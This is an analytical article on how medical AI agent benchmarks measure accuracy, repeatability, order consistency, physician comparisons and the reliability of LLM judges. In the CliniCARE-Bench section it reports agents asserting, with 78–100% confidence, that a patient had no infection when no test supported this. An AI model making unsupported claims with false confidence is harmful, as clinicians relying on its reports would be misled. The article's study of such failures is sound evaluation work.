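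*CliniCARE-Bench*, published in August 2026, has a way to count such errors. Its 750 cases come from 25 audit questions, such as whether a patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours after a CT scan. The agent searches the chart and the relevant policies, then returns one of four verdicts: yes, no, not enough data, or medically ambiguous. The researchers define agreement as the share of cases in which every run returns the same verdict, whether right or wrong:

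agreement = pass^k + share of cases with the same wrong verdict in all k runs

Five agents each ran three times on 148 of the cases. The table gives the results in percent. The last column, which can be calculated from the others, is the chance that a verdict is correct when all three runs agree on it.

| Model | Correct on a single run | Correct all 3 times (pass^3) | Same wrong verdict all 3 times | Agreement | Correct when all 3 agree |
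|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.7 | 64.2 | 15.5 | 79.7 | 81 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.8 | 63.5 | 13.5 | 77.0 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3 | 60.8 | 15.5 | 76.4 | 80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.3 | 59.5 | 18.9 | 78.4 | 76 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.6 | 48.0 | 20.9 | 68.9 | 70 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had higher agreement than GPT-5.5, but it passed fewer cases in all three runs and repeated more of its mistakes. Ranking the two models by consistency alone would therefore be misleading.

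Asking a model three times and trusting only unanimous verdicts improves accuracy modestly. The chance of a correct verdict rises from 72% to 82% for GPT-5.5, from 70% to 76% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and by seven to nine percentage points for the other three models. The runs disagree on 20% to 31% of cases, which someone else then has to settle.

Across the five agents, about 55% of the wrong verdicts came from cases in which all three runs made the same mistake. The other 45% came from cases in which the runs disagreed, so a reviewer who saw all three verdicts would have had a warning. These results support a weaker version of the researchers' conclusion, which is that the agents are mostly "stably" wrong and that repeating a query will therefore not reveal the error.

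The error rates would probably be lower on the full benchmark, because the 148 cases deliberately include many with one of the two undecided verdicts, where every agent had its lowest pass^3. The reference verdicts were decided by a vote among three of the models in the table, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were given the complete decision rules. Clinicians who checked a sample agreed with 64 of 70 of these verdicts. In some of the "same wrong verdict" cases, the reference verdict may therefore be wrong or disputable, and the three models that voted may have had an advantage.

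One case shows why a repeated verdict can look trustworthy. A patient with cirrhosis came to the hospital with fluid in the abdomen and hepatic encephalopathy, a confused state that liver failure can cause. Infection of the fluid is a common trigger of this confusion. Doctors check for it by drawing a sample with a needle, but the chart contained no such test. Nobody could confirm or rule out the infection, so the reference verdict is "not enough data".

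The researchers gave this case once to each of 16 agents. Twelve answered yes, one answered no, and three gave the reference verdict. Of the 13 that answered yes or no, seven stated that the patient had no infection, with no test result to support this. These 13 agents reported 78% to 100% confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol, the one that answered no, reported 88% confidence even though it noted that a likely trigger had never been investigated.

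A majority vote among these products would have given the wrong answer, 12 to 3. None of the three agents that reached the correct verdict met any of the benchmark's criteria for a sound investigation. Although this compares different agents rather than repeated runs of one, the agreement between different vendors' models suggests that the mistake was systematic. Over the full benchmark, all 16 agents also erred toward definite answers. They gave one in 21% to 55% of the cases that called for an undecided verdict, but held back in only 7% to 17% of the cases that had a definite answer.

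### How MedAgentBench checks an order

An agent that writes in the medical record is consistent only if its orders stay the same as well as its conclusions. Later researchers studied this with *MedAgentBench*, a Stanford test built by Jiang, Black and colleagues (2025). In half of its 300 tasks, the agent retrieves information from the record. In the other half, it writes something, such as a blood pressure reading, a referral or a prescription for potassium. Some tasks are conditional. In one type, the agent looks up a patient's last hemoglobin A1C, a measure of long-term blood sugar, and orders a new test only if the result is more than a year old.

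The agent can use nine functions and has at most eight rounds to finish a task. Judging from the published scores, 90 tasks need one step, 120 need two, and 90 need three or more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, the best model in the original test, completed all the one-step tasks, 82% of the two-step tasks and 23% of the longer ones.

The benchmark never places the agents' orders. The simulated record system takes about 90 seconds to start, so restarting it after every task would have been slow. The researchers therefore let agents read from it but not write to it. When an agent submits an order, the software checks only that the text has a valid format, then returns a success message. Afterwards, a grader compares the order with hand-written rules.

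Each model attempted each task once, so the results cannot show whether a wrong order would happen again. Jiang and colleagues rejected pass@k because a single wrong action can harm a patient. That is a good argument against pass@k, but it does not apply to pass^k, which penalizes any failure. The researchers named repeated runs of the writing tasks as future work.

### The same order, five times

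The September 2026 study *Same Patient, Different Order* carried out those repeated runs on 50 MedAgentBench tasks, the first ten from each of the five task types that can involve an order. It ran two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, five times on each task at each of two temperatures, with every input held fixed: 0.05, which makes the output nearly deterministic, and 0.7. This gave 1,000 runs in total.

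They then compared the orders field by field instead of comparing the verdicts. Two orders counted as the same only if they had the same contents and went to the same address on the record server. A narrower comparison covered only clinical content, such as the code for the test or drug, the recorded value and the dose, and ignored harmless differences in labels. For example, an "Orthopaedic surgical referral" and an "Orthopedic surgery referral" with the same procedure code counted as the same order.

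The table shows the number of tasks, out of 50 for each setting. The rows on differences cover only the tasks in the first row, because orders cannot differ on a task where the model never placed one.

| | Qwen3-4B, temp. 0.05 | Qwen3-4B, temp. 0.7 | Llama-3.1-8B, temp. 0.05 | Llama-3.1-8B, temp. 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an order in at least one run | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
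| Order present in some runs, absent in others | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Orders went to different addresses | 3 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Clinical content differed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Orders differed but the verdict did not | 3 | 10 | 3 | 22 |
| Average pass rate | 31% | 30% | 22% | 18% |

With Llama at temperature 0.7, the orders differed between runs on all 43 tasks where it placed any. Llama failed 22 of those tasks in all five runs, so the scores on those 22 don't show that its orders varied.

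In one task, the agent had to record a blood pressure of 118/77. It filed "118/77" under the code for systolic pressure (the upper number) in one run, 118 under the code for diastolic pressure (the lower number) in another, and 77 under the diastolic code in a third. A diastolic pressure of 118 would mean severe hypertension, while 77 is normal. In a task about low magnesium, the agent ordered a gram of the drug in one run and recorded an observation instead in another.

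In 26 tasks, the agent placed an order in some runs but not others. Of the 130 runs of these tasks, 72 contain no order, and in 61 of those the agent had declared the task finished. Leaving out the order is sometimes correct for the conditional tasks, but the correct action is the same in every identical run, so at least one run of each task must be wrong.

To check whether differences in the address matter, the researchers sent the same referral to two addresses on the record server that comes with MedAgentBench. The server created the referral sent to its specific address for referrals and rejected the one sent to its general address. During the benchmark, however, the agent receives a success message either way, so it has no reason to try again. A misaddressed referral would not have earned a pass, because none of the 251 passing runs in the study used an address that the server would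 refuse.

The more runs there are, the more chances there are for a task's orders to differ at least once. The study therefore also reports the average share of pairs of runs whose orders differed, which does not automatically grow with the number of runs. As the temperature increased, this share rose from 8% to 29% for Qwen and from 33% to 78% for Llama. The number of tasks on which Llama's orders differed also rose, partly because it placed orders on many more tasks at the higher temperature. But of the 20 tasks where it placed orders at both temperatures, ten became inconsistent at the higher one and none became consistent.

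### Limits of the rerun study

These rates are almost no evidence of how frontier models behave. The two models have four and eight billion parameters, and the researchers compressed them to run on a single consumer graphics card. They chose models of this size because a hospital could run them without sending patient data to an outside company. Both models failed most of the tasks. All five runs passed with differing orders in only two cases, and in both cases only the label had changed. The study therefore shows that weak agents fail inconsistently, but it doesn't show that capable agents' orders vary when they succeed.

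The original MedAgentBench also makes agents write out each server request themselves, which caused many of the misaddressed and malformed orders. A second version removed that requirement. The tasks are not a random sample, and tasks of the same type tend to fail together. For example, all of Qwen's differences in orders came from the referral tasks.

Less compression did not make Qwen consistent. In a rerun at temperature 0.7 with twice the numerical precision, Qwen no longer sent orders to different addresses, but the number of tasks with an order missing from some runs rose from four to 12. All ten tasks that had been inconsistent before remained inconsistent.

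A score can hide differences between runs whatever the size of the model. On PhysicianBench, any acceptable dose of the right drug can pass, so two passing runs could order different doses for the same patient. Both doses would often be reasonable, as two doctors' choices might be, but pass^3 would not show how often they differ. The logs of repeated runs contain the orders, and *Same Patient, Different Order* comes with code for comparing them. The same comparison on frontier models' logs would show whether their orders are more or less stable than their verdicts.

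## Why do other studies find models outperforming physicians?

In 2026, *Nature* and *Science* published three studies in which a language model outperformed physicians on hospital cases. That year, the best agent on PhysicianBench completed fewer than half of its tasks. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers count as success. In the three studies, success mainly means naming the right disease, while a PhysicianBench run fails if a single required order is missing. The physicians also worked under conditions that probably lowered their scores. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in the study most like PhysicianBench, the model also prescribed more completely than the physicians.

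### An agent that diagnoses and treats

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Kather et al., 2026) describes MIRA, an agent that handles an emergency patient from the first question to hospital admission. It runs on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and works in a simulated health record through FHIR. A second language model plays the patient, using the history in a real patient's chart. MIRA questions the patient, requests examination findings, blood tests and scans, prescribes drugs, orders operations and admits the patient with a diagnosis. According to The Decoder, it has eleven tools and more than 85,000 options, most of which are procedures.

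The 574 cases come from MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital database, and every patient had one of eight conditions: appendicitis (148 patients), cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder, 129), pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung, 90), diverticulitis (54), pancreatitis (52), urinary tract infection (49), pneumonia (29) or pancreatic cancer (23). MIRA diagnosed 88.9% of them correctly. It was not given this list and could name any disease. But the set contained no patients with any of the dozens of other causes of abdominal pain, many of which are harmless.

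An LLM judge decided whether each diagnosis matched the record, and a match in broad category was enough. For example, the judge's instructions count a bile duct stone with "possible cholecystitis" as correct for a patient with acute cholecystitis, although a stone in the duct may need a separate procedure. The judge applied this lenient standard reliably. A physician who checked a sample of its verdicts agreed with 96.5% of them.

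The choice of cases also favored clear answers. The researchers required the emergency department's diagnosis to fit the one at discharge, which removed patients whose illness became apparent only days later. They then dropped 26 of 600 sampled cases because the record lacked essential evidence, such as a chest X-ray from another hospital. In the review file published with Kather and colleagues' paper, a referee objected that real diagnoses are often ambiguous. The researchers replied that they had removed incomplete records and kept patients with vague complaints.

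When MIRA requested a test that the real patient never had, the software returned "N/A". The researchers defend this as safer than inventing a result. However, MIRA could infer from any scan report it received that a doctor in Boston had thought the scan worth ordering. MIRA's orders created entries on a FHIR server, as on PhysicianBench, but treatment did not change the simulated patient's condition.

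For the comparison, physicians worked through 311 of the cases, questioning the same simulated patient and choosing from the same tests in a graphical interface. The first group had four residents and two specialists. After referees called this a weak comparison, the researchers recruited a second group of four board-certified physicians with seven to eleven years of experience. In each group, one physician handled each case.

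The Financial Times' *AI medical tools match or surpass doctors for advice* reports that MIRA diagnosed 87.1% of cases correctly, compared with 78.1% for a panel of six physicians. According to the researchers' counts, however, 78.1% is the accuracy of the four board-certified physicians. Only MIRA was right in 48 cases, and only these physicians were right in 18. Based on the same counts, MIRA was right in about 87.8% of the shared cases and the less experienced group in about 72%. MIRA's lead over the board-certified group has a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 15 points. That interval reflects the choice of patients but not of physicians, and another four physicians might have done noticeably better or worse.

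MIRA requested 51% of the blood values in the real patients' records, compared with 28% for the board-certified physicians. The physicians were better at requesting the scans the real patients had received and at choosing microbiology tests such as cultures. One referee worried that an agent could gain accuracy simply by ordering more tests. MIRA's extra tests were mostly cheap blood tests, and the physicians more often ordered scans that the real patients never had.

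### What MIRA left out after a correct diagnosis

Kather and colleagues also compared treatment, which is the closest any of the studies comes to PhysicianBench's question. The comparison covers 210 patients, the same number that both MIRA and the board-certified physicians diagnosed correctly, excluding pancreatic cancer. A language model checked the prescriptions against one to four guideline items per disease. For cholecystitis, the items were an antibiotic, a painkiller and intravenous fluid. MIRA met an average of 81% of the items per patient, and the physicians met 46%.

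PhysicianBench's all-or-nothing rule would give lower scores to both. Kather and colleagues do not report how many patients received every item, but their counts set limits on it. Among 34 patients with cholecystitis, MIRA prescribed a suitable painkiller for all 34, a suitable antibiotic for 24 and fluid for 18. At most 18 patients can have received all three. At least eight must have, because only 10 went without the antibiotic and 16 without the fluid. The same calculation for all seven diseases gives these ranges:

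| | Average share of items met per patient | Patients who received every item |
|---|---|---|
| MIRA | 81% | 118 to 138 of 210 (56% to 66%) |
| Board-certified physicians | 46% | 13 to 57 of 210 (6% to 27%) |

Even when MIRA had the right diagnosis, it missed at least one guideline item for a third or more of the patients, while the physicians missed at least one for almost three-quarters or more.

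The physicians scored low partly because of how emergency departments divide the work. They prescribed a suitable painkiller for only 24% of the appendicitis patients, compared with 92% for MIRA, but a doctor at first contact may leave such prescriptions to the ward team. MIRA's instructions also listed antibiotics, painkillers and supportive measures to cover, which is close to a checklist of the evaluation criteria. The gap was smaller for some of the most urgent drugs. MIRA prescribed a suitable anticoagulant for 97% of patients with pulmonary embolism, compared with 87% for the physicians. For cholecystitis, the physicians chose a suitable antibiotic more often than MIRA (82% against 71%), although this difference could be due to chance.

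The same division of labor is more extreme for home medications. MIRA documented 95% of the drugs that patients were already taking, while the board-certified physicians documented 12.5%, even though the researchers gave full credit for notes such as "continue home medications". Kather and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to time pressure and priorities in emergency care, and warn that it doesn't prove the AI is clinically superior.

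MIRA did worst at ordering procedures. It requested 115 of the 224 procedures that the real patients had (51%), and the physicians requested 82 (37%). For appendicitis, where one operation is usually enough, MIRA requested all 37. For pancreatitis, it requested 15 of 55. Some of these omissions may not be errors, because the hospital team could have decided on the procedures later in the stay, with information that neither MIRA nor the physicians had.

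### Diagnosis from published cases and emergency charts

The other two studies do not test treatment orders. *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, turns published cases into a test of sequential diagnosis, in which the agent gathers evidence one step at a time. Most of the attention has gone to cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and journals like it publish cases because they are hard or instructive.

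The agent under test starts with a short summary that does not reveal the diagnosis. At each turn it can ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full text of the case and gives only the information the agent requests. If the case does not contain a requested test, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic result. This avoids the hint in MIRA's "N/A", but the invented result may not be what the real patient would have had. Once the agent commits, a language model judge rates its diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the true one, and 4 or 5 counts as correct. The benchmark also adds up the cost of the tests, so an agent that orders every test has a higher total.

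In the first version of the study, from June 2025, a Microsoft system that had OpenAI's o3 act as a panel of doctors solved about 80% of the cases. Twenty-one physicians from the US and the UK averaged 20%, and their tests cost more. The researchers did not let the physicians use search engines, language models or other reference sources. Most of the physicians were primary care doctors, who would normally refer such patients to specialists. The ban makes sense for measuring what doctors can do unaided, but the fourfold gap is weak evidence of how the system compares with doctors who can look things up and call a specialist.

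The most accurate configuration, at 85.5%, ran several copies of the panel on the same case and had another panel combine their answers. The study used the repeated runs to improve the final answer and did not report how often a single panel would reach the same diagnosis twice.

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) reports six experiments with OpenAI's o1 models from late 2024. Five used written cases to test the models' lists of possible diagnoses, written reasoning, choice of next steps in a patient's care and estimates of the probability of a disease. Across the reasoning tasks, the model's answers included the correct diagnosis or a close equivalent about 80% of the time, according to M3 Global Research, a market research company. *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia,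 2026) reports that the model also earned a perfect clinical reasoning score 98% of the time.

The sixth experiment used the charts of 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), the researchers graded the diagnosis at three moments between triage (the first quick assessment on arrival) and admission to the hospital. At the earliest stage, o1 named the correct diagnosis or one very close to it for 67% of patients, while the two physicians who read the same charts did so for 55% and 50%. Assuming one answer per patient, that is 51 patients for o1 and 42 and 38 for the physicians. By admission, when the chart contained much more information, o1 reached 82%, only about three points ahead of the better physician.

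This experiment is closer to daily practice than SDBench because the hospital charts were not cleaned up. But it included only 76 patients, so the model's lead of nine patients over one physician could be considerably smaller or larger in another sample. The physicians also could not see or question the patients. Nobody acted on the answers, so neither the model nor the physicians had to order a test or give a drug.

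### High and low scores on the same cases

In a fourth study, models got very high or very low scores on the same cases depending on the scoring rule. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 29 standard cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference. Each case unfolded in stages, and the researchers ran each one three times. Medical students scored the answers against the manual, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. The study did not give physicians the same test.

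Every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the relevant information. But every model failed more than 80% of the time at the start of a case, when it had to produce a differential diagnosis, a list of the diseases that could explain the symptoms. According to 2 Minute Medicine, any answer that was not fully correct counted as a failure. The researchers also combined performance in five areas, including the choice of tests and the treatment, into a score called PrIME-LLM, which averaged between 0.64 and 0.78 depending on the model.

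Differences in grading explain much of the apparent contradiction between a failure rate above 80% on differential diagnosis and the results from Brodeur and colleagues, whose model usually listed the right disease. Suppose a reference list contains six diseases, and a model includes each of them 75% of the time, independently. The patient's actual disease is then on 75% of the model's lists, but only 18% of the lists contain all six (0.75⁶). Brodeur and colleagues would score this model at 75%, and the Boston researchers would report a failure rate of 82%.

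Neither rule is wrong. If the list includes the true disease, a doctor can usually reach the diagnosis eventually. But doctors also use the list to decide which dangerous conditions to rule out first, so a missing condition can matter even if the patient turns out not to have it.

### Whether the scoring explains the gap

| Study | What counts as success | Possible diagnoses | Effect of orders | Runs per case |
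|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRA | Diagnosis in the right category, with treatment scored separately | Any answer allowed, but all patients had one of eight conditions | Entries in a simulated record, with no effect on the patient | One, plus reruns of 80 cases with altered patients |
| SDBench | Diagnosis rated 4 or 5 out of 5, with the cost of tests reported separately | Open | The gatekeeper returns test results, and there is no treatment | No score for repeated success |
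| Brodeur and colleagues, emergency charts | Correct or very close diagnosis | Open | No orders | Apparently one |
| PrIME-LLM | Each question fully correct, or a combined score for five areas | 29 textbook cases | No orders | Three, with mean scores reported |
| PhysicianBench | Every checkpoint passed | 100 consultations in 21 specialties | Entries in a simulated record, which the graders check | Three, with the average and the share passed every time |

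The obvious explanation is that the two sets of studies measure different things. A model needs only one correct answer to name a disease, but it must get many steps right to complete a patient's care, and to do so reliably it must get all of them right on every attempt.

MIRA's results fit this explanation well, because one agent's scores on largely the same patients varied with what was graded. The agent scored 88% for the diagnosis, 81% for the average guideline item once the diagnosis was right, 56% to 66% for all of those items together, and 51% for procedures. The failures on PhysicianBench also fit, because the leading models' reasoning errors were mostly omissions or near misses, and an evaluation that graded only the diagnosis would not have detected many of them.

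The scoring rule may also explain why diagnosis is not an easy category on PhysicianBench. GPT-5.5 completed 46% of its attempts at the diagnosis and interpretation tasks, the same as its overall score. To pass these tasks, the agent must retrieve the right data and write an adequate note as well as reach the correct diagnosis.

Models also seem to repeat correct diagnoses more reliably than successes on whole tasks. Nobody reran MIRA's unchanged cases, but Kather and colleagues reran 80 of them six times each, with a different change to the simulated patient each time. The patient was very anxious, insisted on being healthy, mentioned a friend with similar symptoms who had cancer, spoke only French, spoke only German, or had a different sex. MIRA had diagnosed 75 of the 80 original patients correctly, and it diagnosed those 75 correctly in 409 of 450 altered runs (91%). GPT-5.5, a much stronger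 model, repeats a success on PhysicianBench 76% of the time, even though the case is identical.

This comparison somewhat overstates MIRA's consistency. MIRA was correct in 88% of the altered runs, so if every case were equally hard, it would repeat a success 88% of the time, only slightly less than the 91% observed. It repeats its diagnoses mainly because its accuracy is high. The comparison still supports the explanation, but harder diagnoses would probably vary more between runs.

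### What the explanation leaves open

The scoring rule cannot explain the physicians' results. MIRA's treatment data are evidence against the idea that models can name diseases but doctors can complete the whole task, since the board-certified physicians met every guideline item for at most 27% of patients. Some of that shortfall comes from an unfamiliar interface and a task that emergency doctors usually share with others. But a physician taking PhysicianBench would face the same difficulties, and would have to satisfy every checkpoint using 14 software tools.

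No one has published physician scores on PhysicianBench's 100 tasks, so nobody knows how often a second specialist would meet the standard that the first one set. GPT-5.5's 46% would look impressive if other specialists completed 30% of the tasks under the same rule, but poor if they completed 90%. The only similar evidence is that one healthcare worker completed 13 of 15 tasks on χ-Bench, and one person's results on mainly administrative work don't show how specialists would do on medical consultations.

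The cases also differ in difficulty. PhysicianBench's consultations were selected for needing several steps of reasoning, while MIRA's patients mostly had common emergencies with a well-established treatment. This must explain part of the gap between 89% and 46%, but the published scores don't show how much. SDBench's cases are probably harder to diagnose than PhysicianBench's, though they require nothing after the diagnosis.

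MIRA's scores may also be too high for two reasons unrelated to scoring. First, the simulated patient draws on a history that a doctor wrote afterwards, so it may describe its symptoms more clearly than a frightened person would. Kather and colleagues checked 933 conversations and found none in which the patient gave away the diagnosis, but a clear history can help without naming the disease. Second, MIMIC-IV is available to researchers, and a referee pointed out that GPT-4o may have seen it in training. Both would help the model diagnose patients, and the clear history would help the physicians too.

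The claim about repetition has the least evidence. None of the studies with a physician comparison reports how often the model succeeds on every run of the same case, and none had a physician repeat a case. A physician would remember the patient, so a fair test would need a long gap between attempts or two physicians of similar experience. Without such a test, nobody knows whether GPT-5.5's drop from 46% success on one run to 28% on all three is larger or smaller than the difference between two doctors on two different days.

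MIRA's 311 shared cases would be good for testing this, because the simulator, the guideline items and the physicians' answers already exist. Researchers could run a current model on each case several times and count the patients for whom the diagnosis, the drugs and the procedures were all correct, both on one run and on every run. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, other researchers have already used cases derived from MIRA to evaluate an agent that runs entirely on local computers. They measured the accuracy of its diagnosis and how far its apparent certainty can be trusted, but neither measure would reveal a missing order.

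## How well do benchmark scores, high or low, measure the quality of care?

PhysicianBench, χ-Bench and the studies that compare models with physicians all grade plans, orders or answers. None follows patients to see whether the care worked, so a score can mislead in either direction. A strict pass rule can give a capable agent a low score, a lenient one can reward guessing, and the language model grading the work can be wrong.

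### What the all-or-nothing rule costs

*InclusionMed* tested models from autumn 2026 on PhysicianBench, using the benchmark's own agent software and one run per task. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 62 of the 100 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 61, Gemini 4 Argon 59 and GPT-6 Astra 46. GPT-5.5, an older model from the same company as GPT-6 Astra, had led in the spring with 46.3%.

Fable 5.1 failed 38 tasks, but its published failure rates suggest that it missed only 62 of the 670 checkpoints. That would mean at least 14 of those tasks failed because of a single missed checkpoint. If tasks with one missed checkpoint counted as complete, Fable 5.1 would score at least 76%. By the same arithmetic, GPT-6.1 Sol, which completed 40 tasks, would score at least 68%.

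Whether a single miss should be excused depends on what the agent missed. Liu and colleagues found mostly omissions and near misses in the models' reasoning, but their results did not show which type of checkpoint the models fail most often. Newer results show that the median model of the ten best failed 17.4% of the checkpoints that require an order or other action, 14.6% of those on documentation, 12.8% of those on reasoning and 4.9% of those on data retrieval. Reasoning still accounted for about half of all failures, but only because about half of the checkpoints test reasoning. The high failure rate on actions matters because a missing order is a substantive error, not a difference in wording.

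Physicians might fail many of the tasks too. A physician who met nine out of ten checkpoints, missing the rest at random, would complete only about half of the tasks in PhysicianBench. No physician has published an attempt.

The healthcare worker completed 13 of 15 χ-Bench tasks under an equally strict rule, and both failures involved interpreting a policy. A strict rule therefore doesn't produce low scores by itself, although Chen and colleagues leave a strong human baseline on all 75 tasks to future work. The best agent in the original test scored 28.0%, and none of the 22 models in *InclusionMed* beat it. Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon came closest, with 25.3%.

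### HealthBench Professional, where physicians scored 43.7

*HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, gives the clearest sign that physicians lose points on this kind of test. It uses conversations that physicians wrote with ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for medical staff, covering advice on a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. The model under test writes the next reply, and a judge scores it against a rubric that at least three physicians wrote and finalized for that case.

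The 525 cases are deliberately hard. The researchers started with 15,079 candidates and picked cases that OpenAI's recent models handled badly about 3.5 times as often as random selection would have. In about a third of the cases, the physician was trying to make the model fail. For comparison, the researchers also asked physicians to answer every case, each within their own specialty, with web access and no time limit.

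GPT-5.4 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The same model scored 48.1 without the clinical product, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8, and the physicians scored 43.7.

A rubric score measures how many of the listed points a reply covers, adjusted for the reply's length. Specialists with unlimited time scored below half, but this does not mean they give good care less than half the time, because a reply of three correct sentences can miss most of the list. The researchers also chose the cases by how badly OpenAI's models did on them, which lowers everyone's score and probably lowers those models' scores more than the physicians'.

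The scoring method also affects newer results. *InclusionMed* collected eight replies per case from each model and used GPT-5.4 as the judge. GPT-6 Astra satisfied between 74% and 86% of the rubric items, by weight, in each of eight categories such as medical accuracy and safety. Yet its published scores by type of case imply an overall score between 62 and 65 after the length adjustment. Claude Opus 5.5 satisfied more of the items on accuracy (77% against 76%) and completeness (84% against 74%), but scored lower than GPT-6 Astra in every specialty, probably because its answers were longer.

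A model's rank on this test is also a poor indicator of whether it can finish a consultation. The table compares three results from *InclusionMed*.

| Model | PhysicianBench, tasks completed (%) | χ-Bench, runs completed (%) | HealthBench Professional, score on clinical decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.0 | 25.3 | 57.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.0 | 22.2 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 59.0 | 25.3 | 52.8 |
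| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 55.0 | 21.3 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 53.0 | 12.9 | 41.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46.0 | 16.0 | 63.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40.0 | 14.2 | 62.9 |

Of the models in the table, the two OpenAI models write the best replies about clinical decisions but complete the fewest PhysicianBench tasks. With one run on 100 tasks, a seven-point gap could be chance, but the 16-point gap between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra probably is not. A hospital that chose its agent by the last column could get one that gives excellent advice but fails to place orders.

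OpenAI's result supports a limited claim, that its product's replies covered more of what physicians wanted to see than other physicians' replies did. There is reason for caution even here, because OpenAI built the test from conversations with an earlier product, and the official judge is the same model that powers the product being tested. The Decoder adds that it's unclear how much of the product's 11-point gain over plain GPT-5.4 comes from the clinical setup and how much from the way OpenAI built the benchmark.

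### How far to trust the judge

The PhysicianBench paper reports no comparison of its LLM judges' verdicts with physicians'. Chen and colleagues checked the χ-Bench judge, Claude Opus 4.7, by having a healthcare worker who had not helped build the benchmark grade nine runs by Claude Opus 4.6 against the same rubrics. The worker and the judge agreed on 66 of 69 rubric items and on the outcome of eight of the nine runs.

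Two graders who both pass most items will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The worker passed six of the nine runs and the judge passed seven. Two graders who passed runs at random at those rates would agree 59% of the time (6/9 × 7/9 + 3/9 × 2/9). The worker and judge agreed on 89% of the runs, so κ is 0.73, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That is respectable, but with only nine runs by a single agent, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 52% to nearly 100%.

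Chen and colleagues also had GLM-5.2, a model from a different company, regrade three agents.

| Agent | pass@1, Claude judge | pass@1, GLM judge | pass^3, Claude judge | pass^3, GLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.0 | 21.8 | 18.7 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 9.3 | 8.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 18.7 | 16.4 | 12.0 | 10.7 |

In the regrading, Opus 4.6 lost 14 of its 63 successful runs, and its lead over GPT-5.5 shrank from 16 runs to two. Opus 4.6 was the only agent from the original judge's model family and lost the most runs. This suggests favoritism, but *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three frontier judges preferred their own models' answers on four clinical tasks and found no systematic preference. The regrading also doesn't show which judge was right. In the small human check, the Claude judge passed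 the one disputed run and the healthcare worker failed it, which is weak evidence that Claude was too lenient.

Judges can differ far more than this. Buckley and colleagues collected 9,217 scores that physicians had given to written answers in seven studies, including the emergency charts on which o1 beat two physicians. They asked language models to score the same answers with the same rubrics. On a set of diagnostic cases with a 19-point rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an average of 74%, the same as the physicians, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude Opus 4.6 gave 57%. A judge's strictness also varied by task, so a researcher could not correct for it with a single adjustment. Claude scored hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 17 points below the physicians and the emergency charts four points above them.

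The physicians' scores were also an imperfect measure. Using the 19-point rubric, two physicians gave scores within 10% of each other on only 67% of the answers.

A second judge is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three inexpensive LLM judges with human graders on nine sets of material, one of them from the original HealthBench. On HealthBench items, the judges matched the physicians' majority verdict 70% to 80% of the time. The researchers also ran a much cheaper grading model that returns only probabilities. Where that model was most confident but wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about half the time if their mistakes had been independent. More expensive models from the same vendors repeated the errors too.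 Some of the 88% agreement between the Claude and GLM judges on the outcomes of χ-Bench runs could therefore be shared error.

Training the judge model on a fairly small number of physician-scored cases can reduce these problems. Buckley and colleagues trained a smaller open model on physicians' scores for between two and 46 cases per task. Its agreement with the physicians on the 19-point rubric rose from 46% to 61%, and on three of five tasks it agreed with physicians at least as often as they agreed with one another. It also reproduced the main findings of five published studies, several by members of the same group. However, if the physicians who scored the training cases were too lenient, the trained judge will be too.

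### How a noisy judge makes a steady agent look inconsistent

A judge that always misreads a certain phrase fails the agent on every run, which lowers the score without making the agent look erratic. Random grading errors, however, can make a consistent agent look erratic. If an agent writes three equally good plans and the judge wrongly rejects one, the record shows two passes and a failure, as it would if the agent had made a mistake.

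χ-Bench gives an idea of the size of the effect. Over all three jobs, the judge's three votes were split on 6.6% of rubric items. In a split, one vote of the three is out of line, so a single vote departs from the majority about 2.2% of the time. PhysicianBench has 4.55 reasoning and documentation checkpoints per task on average. If one vote with that much noise decided each of them, a flawless run would pass with a probability of 0.978^4.55, or about 90%. Three flawless runs would all pass only 74% of the time. An agent that never varied would appear to drop 16 points between pass@1 and pass^3.

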